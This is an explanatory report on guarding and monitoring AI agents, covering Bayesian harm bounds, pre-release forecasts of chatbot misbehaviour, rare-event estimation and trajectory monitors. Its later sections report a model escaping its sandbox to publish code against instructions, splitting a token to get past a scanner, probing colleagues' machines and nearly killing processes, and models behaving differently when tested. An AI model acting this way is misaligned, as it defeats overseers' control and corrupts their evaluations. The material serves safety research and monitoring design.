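The clean record is encouraging but short. Even if the AI needed rescuing on one flight in eight on average, there would be a 6% chance of 21 flights in a row without a rescue. Commercial aviation standards are far stricter and require evidence that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No series of test flights could be long enough to show that, so engineers rely on guards whose behaviour they can analyse.

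In September 2024, the X-62A tested a program called Guardrails, which blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within its limits. Blending them avoids an abrupt switch from one controller to the other. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying in these tests, but a pilot trying to break the limits is probably a harder test than an AI trying to fly well.

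The work has since spread to ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16, in which the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported that the X-62A, under AI control, intercepted a live target 27 times across eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that all the X-62A's test flights still carry a safety pilot.

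### What a general-purpose agent lacks

The engineer with the overnight agent would like a guard of this kind. She would only have to predict whether she could still recover after the agent acts, not what it will try. But three things that make Auto GCAS possible are missing or incomplete in her case.

Known physics and a handful of measurements are enough to calculate where an F-16 will be in five seconds. No comparable equations give the effect of an AI agent's email to a supplier, which depends on what the supplier already knows and decides to do. People and other programs also react to what the agent does, whereas the ground stays where it is.

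Without such a model, it is hard to say which states are recoverable. The engineer can still identify them for some parts of the job. Keeping deleted files for a day makes any deletion recoverable for that long, and disposable copies, like those Sistla and colleagues used, make changes recoverable until she applies them. People built these recoverable sets rather than discovering them, and the sets cover only what happens inside the company's network.

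The usual fallback for an agent is to pause it, which works when the agent is editing a copy of the code. But an agent halfway through moving a customer database to a new server is like an aircraft in flight, which can't simply stop. Pausing the agent could leave half the records on each server and customers unable to log in. A trusted fallback would have to finish or reverse the move, and somebody would have to write and test that program for every job of this kind.

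The comparison can still apply to agents if overseers restrict them to tasks whose effects the overseers know how to undo, just as a pilot might fly only at high altitude. This restriction rules out other tasks, including many that make a general-purpose agent worth having.

### A bound on the probability of harm

If nobody can write down the equations, a learning system might estimate them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest a guard based on this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The guard would check each action an agent proposes and reject it if the probability of harm might be too high.

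The true probability of harm is unknown because several theories about the world may fit the data. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote could give the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. But the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's, so it is a safe upper limit. A single member who greatly overestimates harm could then block every action, so the method removes members whose theories have become too implausible.

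In the method, every theory starts with a *prior* probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the others. The result is each theory's *posterior* probability. The guard ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The main bound is then:

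true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time.

Suppose the overnight agent proposes to delete a folder, and the guard has four theories about what the folder is for, each with a prior of 25%.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that deleting the folder does harm |
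|---|---|---|
| Scratch space | 60% | 0.1% |
| Old test results | 30% | 0.5% |
| Files that another program may use | 8% | 20% |
| Only copy of the customer archive | 2% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average chance of harm is 3.6%. If the engineer accepts any risk under 5%, a guard that uses this average lets the agent delete the folder.

With α = 5%, the cautious guard drops the fourth theory, which has 2% of the total, and keeps the other three. Their highest estimate is 20%, so the guard rejects the deletion. But the condition requires δ to be more than 5% ÷ 25% = 20%, so the engineer can be only just under 80% confident in the bound. If she sets α = 1%, her confidence rises to nearly 96%, but the guard now keeps the fourth theory and the bound rises to 90%, which makes it more cautious.

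The proof relies on Bayes' rule. If the true theory is on the list, bad luck may lower its posterior for a while, but the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price isn't expected to rise, which has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times what you paid. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays above α. In that case the guard always keeps the true theory, because no combined posterior can exceed 100%, and the highest estimate among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true one.

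They also prove a version for independent samples from an unchanging source. Given enough samples, the guard can use only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the result doesn't establish how many samples are enough. An agent's data also aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

### What the bound assumes

The largest assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If the list leaves it out, the bound guarantees nothing. Yudkowsky's 11th-century man would have this problem, because no theory on his list includes the physics of an air conditioner. Even when the list includes the true theory, 95% confidence with a million equally likely theories requires α to be below one in twenty million, so the guard must keep many far-fetched theories.

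Someone must also define harm as something that either happens or doesn't, and supply relevant data. The definition could be in ordinary language, and the theories would cover its possible meanings. The theorem applies to exact posteriors, which are impractical to calculate for anything as complicated as a company's network. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to approximate them, and they list its errors among their open problems. In particular, an agent might learn to find actions that the neural network wrongly rates as safe.

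They tested the method in a small simulated game. On each turn, an agent chooses one of ten slot machines with unknown average payouts. If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent has a reason to prefer the dangerous machines. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, the guard behaved much as the folder example suggests. With α near zero, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At middling values, it did about as well as a guard that used the weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse, so the extra caution gave no clear advantage in this game.

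Small risks also add up over a long job. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at some point in the game is about 93%. An overnight agent may take 5,000 steps. Even if the guard blocks every step with more than a 0.01% chance of harm, the chance of harm over the night could be as high as 39%.

They give more thought than most to an agent that interferes with the evidence. One theory might correctly predict when harm happens, and another when the log records harm. While the log works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If the agent disables the log, the data will favour the wrong theory from then on. Before that happens, a guard with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it can reject the first attempt to tamper with the log if the correct theory counts tampering as harm. Ashby's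 thermometer would likewise need a guard that treats the hand-warmer itself as harmful and doesn't wait for the water to cool.

In 2025, Bengio and a partly different group of researchers expanded the approach into a proposal called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own in the world. It would generate theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty among those theories. One use would be as a guardrail for another AI system. Before that system acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to build it.

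An estimator without goals would have no reason to help the agent get past the guard, which addresses one obvious weakness of using one AI system to check another. The estimator could still be wrong, and the bound doesn't cover errors in the approximation. A good estimate of harm also doesn't provide a fallback if the guard rejects every action. The slot-machine game ended when that happened, but an agent halfway through moving a database needs something safe to do next.

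## Forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour before release

A company about to release a chatbot needs to forecast how often the new model will misbehave over the next few billion conversations, whereas a guard that checks an agent's actions one by one needs to estimate the harm of each action. The company is forecasting a rate, like the engineer's forecast of 8 bad jobs in 400, but its forecast is harder to make because the behaviour that worries it most may never have occurred in a test.

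Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a method for forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before its release. Anthropic's method extrapolates from test queries that came close to causing a failure, while OpenAI's replays old conversations using the new model and counts what goes wrong.

### The worst of 100,000 queries

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply on the next try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. A test that tries each query once records only whether the behaviour occurred. Such a test would almost certainly miss the behaviour both for a query that produces it one time in ten thousand and for one that produces it one time in a million, although their elicitation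 probabilities differ a hundredfold.

Suppose a tester has measured this probability for 1,000 queries and wants to estimate how high it would be for the worst of 100,000. The top 1% of her queries have a probability of at least one in a million, and the single highest has one in ten thousand. The probability therefore rose 100-fold from the worst query in a hundred to the worst in a thousand. If it rose 100-fold with every further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 would reach 1%, the worst of 100,000 would reach 100%, and the worst of a million would reach 10,000%, which is impossible.

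Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. As *p* approaches 1, −log *p* approaches zero and the score rises without limit, so a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 1. In the example, each tenfold increase adds about 0.41 to the score, which is the same as shrinking −log *p* by a third:

| Number of queries | −log *p* of the worst | Score | Elicitation probability |
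|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of random quantities, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, this pattern implies that, for high scores,

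log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition its *S* is 1/*n*, so

−log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

Jones and colleagues print the last line with a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from the line above it. In the example, *a* is about −5.68 and *b* about −19.5, and the printed formula would put the top 1% of queries at a probability of 98.6% instead of one in a million. The minus sign is presumably a misprint, since forecasts made with it would have been useless. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

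The tester finds *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in her test set. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the regular way models' errors shrink during training. They then check whether a model's scores follow the pattern, but they don't prove that the scores must.

### How accurate the line is

For the main check, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information on each of 19 dangerous topics. They scored each query by the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, which they calculated from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

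The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts' average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. The probabilities were tiny, so despite these large relative errors, the average errors were all below two percentage points in absolute terms.

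The paper reports that 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally very inaccurate. The errors tended to be overestimates, which are safer because an underestimate makes a risky model look safe. Forecasts from the line underestimated the true risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those from the bell curve.

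A specific answer is a poor proxy for harm because a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The researchers also tested the method on power-seeking and self-preservation, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job). Its forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no prompt in the test set had made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge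 that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions might not reflect how it behaves in other settings.

A release can be unsafe even when the forecast risk for the worst query is low, because small risks add up over many queries, as they do over the steps of a long job. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the total risk, and found that it could be high even when each query's probability of misbehaviour was low.

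Outside researchers got worse results on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Their explanation is that a test set can lack a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the tester fits her line to ordinary prompts, whose scores carry little information about the attacks. Anthropic's experiments were less exposed to this problem because one model generated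 all the queries on a topic from the same instruction, which probably made them more alike than real queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to be easier to forecast, because better extrapolation alone cannot fix this problem. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model so that its worst scores in deployment follow the trend from the test set. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score less meaningful.

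### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method needs no curve. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how to forecast a new model's behaviour from conversations that people had with its predecessor. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
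2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a measuring procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the rate in the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The fifth step makes the method unusually testable, because it produces a published forecast that later turns out right or wrong. Williams and colleagues applied the method to ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out business customers, users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, and conversations with attached files.

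The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content the model should not produce, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a job. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled each reply.

For GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The second was that it would beat OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a standard test of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

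### What the replays got right and wrong

Some of the forecasts were very good and some were poor. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
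| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that one kind of lying would triple. A forecast of no change would have missed this increase.

Across three releases, Williams and colleagues also checked whether each forecast correctly predicted if a rate would rise or fall. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The predicted direction comes from comparing the old and new models' simulated rates, so a simulation that always underestimates the real rate can still get the direction right. For hateful content, for example, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

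The gap between 92% and 54% slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave any unsafe answers to the test prompts, so it predicted no change and was scored as wrong each time. The 13 cases also leave out the smaller changes. With those included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

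Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of misbehaviour category and model release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knew which kinds were common would get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

The simulation did not outperform a harder baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This helps explain the result, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

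The second hypothesis did better, with p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation. They registered their first forecasts before the release, then replaced them with improved ones after it, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. Correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse on both hypotheses. To their credit, they publish all three versions.

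The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors had this cause, and without it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

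Better engineering may therefore fix much of the problem for a chatbot. The problem is harder for an agent such as the engineer's, which may call tools hundreds of times in a job and change files as it goes. A developer can't test an unreleased model on real systems, because it might cause the harm she is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated ending to the same job and asked which was real. With no extra help for the simulator, the third model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original job's record, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

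### When the model can tell it is being tested

A model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave differently as a result. A forecast based on tests can then be badly wrong even with a perfect method and plenty of data. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves when it suspects one, but otherwise misbehaves in one job in 1,000. Testers will measure a rate of one in 100,000, a hundredth of the real rate.

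*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, describes a few studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators about their abilities or training objectives. It adds that the evidence comes mainly from laboratories, so its implications for ordinary use are quite uncertain.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise different tests. In a fresh session, they gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests, and mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

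The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how people were checking it. These signs appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

The simulated conversations were close to real ones on all three of the team's measures of awareness of being tested, each within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use. Even if a model recognised 14% of simulated conversations (2.6 times 5.4%) and behaved perfectly in those, the forecast rate of misbehaviour would be only 14% lower than if it had suspected nothing.

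This is probably the strongest argument for the replay method, but the test had a weakness: GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model, and it might notice that it didn't write them. Somewhat reassuringly, GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. But these figures would miss any suspicions that a model left out of its written reasoning.

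Anthropic's method does not correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. If the test queries look like tests, the elicitation probabilities reflect how the model behaves in tests, and the fitted line extrapolates that behaviour to a larger number of queries.

### Behaviour nobody has named

Somebody has to define a behaviour before calculating its elicitation probability, so the method used by Jones and colleagues gives no information about undefined behaviour. They wrote questions about shutdown, for example, so they can forecast how often a model will choose to avoid it.

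The replay method does better because in its third step a program searches the simulated replies for anything new. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran the search on a simulation of that release and found that it would have caught the behaviour before any user saw it. The overseer only had to recognise the behaviour as misbehaviour when the search brought it up, without having imagined it beforehand. This is one success with one fairly common behaviour, and they describe it as limited evidence. It was also the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT over that period, so they could not test the search on others.

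The search can miss very rare behaviours, however. In testing their third hypothesis, the researchers assume that it will find any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour has to occur in roughly 0.003% of them, or 20 times on average, for the researchers to be confident that it will appear at least ten times.

A much rarer failure will usually not appear at all. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a simulation of one million is

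1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a chatbot fails in a particular way once in every 10 million conversations, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After release, a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures. These figures are only a first approximation, since such estimates assume that failures are independent and conditions stay the same, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes. A company can tolerate 100 rude remarks, but even one case of help with a serious attack may be too many.

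### Outputs too rare to sample

If random sampling takes too long, a tester can look for failures where they are likely and then correct for having looked there. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain code word, which appears in one prompt in a million. The tester writes 1,000 prompts and puts the word in half of them, and 300 replies show the behaviour. She made the word 500,000 times as common as it is in real use, so she divides by 500,000:

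(300 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 500,000 = 0.0000006

The real rate is six in ten million. With this method, called *importance sampling*, she can estimate that rate from 1,000 prompts, while random sampling could barely do so from ten million. The method works only if she knows, or finds out, that the code word matters.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with an approach that doesn't require finding any failures. They used both to estimate how often very small models would produce a particular word or word fragment in response to random text. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

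The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's internal activity. In one version, a researcher records the model's internal state on 65,000 inputs and splits each state into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and the researcher counts how many would produce the rare output. The count is right only if the two parts vary independently.

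Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other method because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A more worrying case is a model that uses clues to detect whether it is in training and misbehaves only when it is not. If testers don't know the clues, they may never find an input that makes the model misbehave.

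Several groups have since extended this work to larger models or added new methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) replaces the assumption that the two parts are independent with a step-by-step search through the model's internal states, and reports that the best-ranked method depends on how computation is counted. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes deliberately making a model more harmful by altering its internal activity, then correcting the result as in the code-word example. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the testing to partial replies that seem likely to end in misbehaviour.

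Such methods are hard to evaluate without knowing the right answer, so Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, generated a billion replies from a small model, 50 million to each of 20 prompts. They labelled the replies for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour in which the behaviour occurred at rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. A method has to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time, in replies that resemble those the model would give naturally.

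No method produced realistic examples of the behaviour with little computing time. Writing a special instruction for the model was quick, but using more computing time to choose the instruction did not make the replies resemble natural ones. When Xun and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it swear, one of the replies was mostly gibberish with a swear word in it. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples worked better, but only after about a million runs. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, finding each genuine example takes 100,000 replies on average, and a better method was meant to avoid generating that many.

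A simple text search can recognise the behaviours in this benchmark. When Xun and colleagues tried two behaviours that take judgement to recognise, including false claims to have a body, every method did worse. They caution that a method that does badly on the benchmark may still work for some particular behaviour. But nobody yet has a dependable, low-compute way to study one-in-ten-million failures, and someone must define what counts as a failure before using any of these methods.

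### What the forecasts assume about future use

Both laboratories' methods rely on future queries resembling earlier ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source and differ only in number, while Williams and colleagues assume that people will talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one.

For common behaviour, forecasts seem to get only somewhat worse when this assumption doesn't hold. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much weaker models. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. This suggests that outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's private records, can also make useful forecasts from public data such as WildChat.

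Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a forecast of the worst case can be wrong by any amount if the deployment is large enough, even when test queries and real queries are almost identical overall. If one in ten million real queries is of a new and dangerous kind, the average barely changes, but the worst case changes completely.

A new model is likely to receive new kinds of queries, because a more capable model attracts people with harder jobs and developers connect it to tools its predecessor never had. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. If the engineer's agent gains access to the customer database next month, this month's conversations can't show how it will behave there.

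Attackers are a further problem because they change their queries in response to the model. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt. A real attacker who finds a query that works 1.7% of the time can resend it, and 100 tries give about an 82% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also post the query online, which would make it more common than one in 100,000 queries.

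Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people actually send. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model had come to the behaviour, and the developer could estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. However, the developer still wouldn't learn about a new kind of query until somebody sent one.

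## Live monitoring of AI agents

Forecasts based on old conversations can't cover behaviour that appears only when a model is given a new kind of task, so people have to watch for it while the model is working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had misbehaved in ways the company's pre-release tests had not captured. Staff found the misbehaviour because they had allowed only limited internal access to the model and were monitoring its use.

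### A model that kept trying

One of the model's jobs was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement and had been instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block access to the outside. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its entry.

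OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of record-breaking entries cited it. One was from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI model. Nobody was hurt, but publication becomes irreversible almost immediately, so a monitor that responds only after publication is too late. The problem needed to be detected in the hour before. An overseer can notice an agent repeatedly probing its sandbox's restrictions, but gets no such warning if the agent gets through on its first attempt.

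According to the newsletter thezvi, the model behaved this way because OpenAI had trained it to keep working without giving up, and it applied this to the limits of its sandbox as well. If so, someone could have predicted the general tendency, but hardly the particular contest or weakness.

### Judging the whole sequence

In another job, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to recover them from the system that graded the work. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

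A control that checks each action separately would flag little here, because the individual steps can look acceptable. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of everything the agent has done so far. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. OpenAI sums up the change with the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

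Answering that question requires predicting an outcome. The monitor's prediction can be wrong, but it is easier than the one the engineer would have to make at seven in the evening, because the monitor makes it partway through the job and can use the agent's earlier steps as evidence.

Schneider's monitors also keep track of the past, but only through rules written in advance. A trajectory monitor can react to a trick that no rule covers, as long as it can detect that the agent is working around a limit, but the overseer gives up the proofs that a fixed rule makes possible.

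### The terms of return

OpenAI made three other changes before it restored access. It turned the observed failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long jobs, because it had found that its models tended to forget them. It also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done in a long session.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples of the misses:

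- The model started a second coding agent with a setting that removes safety checks, though it didn't need that setting.
- When a resource went missing, it explored other machines in its owner's area and tried without success to get into machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands got stuck, it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

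"Low severity" seems a generous label for the last example, since the agent would have done damage if the command had worked. More basically, the replay consisted of misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed, so it couldn't measure how well the monitor catches kinds that everyone had missed. OpenAI adds that a replayed agent doesn't always attempt the same thing again.

OpenAI restored limited access, with monitoring still in place. When the monitor flags suspicious activity, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can resume the session if the alarm was false. The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt people less.

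One drawback of leaving the decision to the user is that the user, who knows best what the job requires, also wants it finished. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting what an AI system produces.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a *signal detection task*. The overseer collects clues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. She is looking for harmful sequences of actions among harmless ones, and there are four possible results:

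| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sequence is harmful** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sequence is harmless** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Most monitors score how suspicious a sequence looks and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold* that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and only a better monitor can reduce both.

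Even an excellent monitor can raise mostly false alarms when harmful sequences are rare. Suppose that 10 sequences in a million are harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.001) and only 9 or 10 true ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, a person would spend about 168 hours to find the 9 or 10 harmful sequences.

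Moving the threshold changes the bargain. The next table assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful sequences form two bell curves of the same width:

| False alarms per million sequences | Harmful sequences caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 8.5 | 8% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 40% |

An overseer whose only reviewer is tired might prefer the last row, even though it misses three harmful sequences in ten. The choice depends on how much harm a missed sequence would do, which the overseer has to predict. The last row may be fine if the agent can only delete recoverable files, but even the first row leaves some risk if the agent can email the customer list to a stranger.

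Frequent alarms also affect the people who answer them. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, and that past experience and the perceived downsides of stepping in shape how they interpret a clue. After 100 false alarms in a row, a reviewer may well dismiss the next one after a glance.

A second check helps filter out false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful reviewer reads the 1,010 alarms, keeps 95% of the true ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 50 false alarms and 9 true ones remain, so a person who looks at them finds a real problem about 15% of the time. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, because the second adds nothing when the same innocent-looking clue triggers the same error in both.

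OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automatic layers of this kind, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the lowest layer uses detectors that take little compute and have a low threshold, so they catch as much as possible but also raise false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent work. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run its own code in isolation to examine the evidence. For the most sensitive work, a further automatic investigation compares the monitored agent's record with network logs to determine whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

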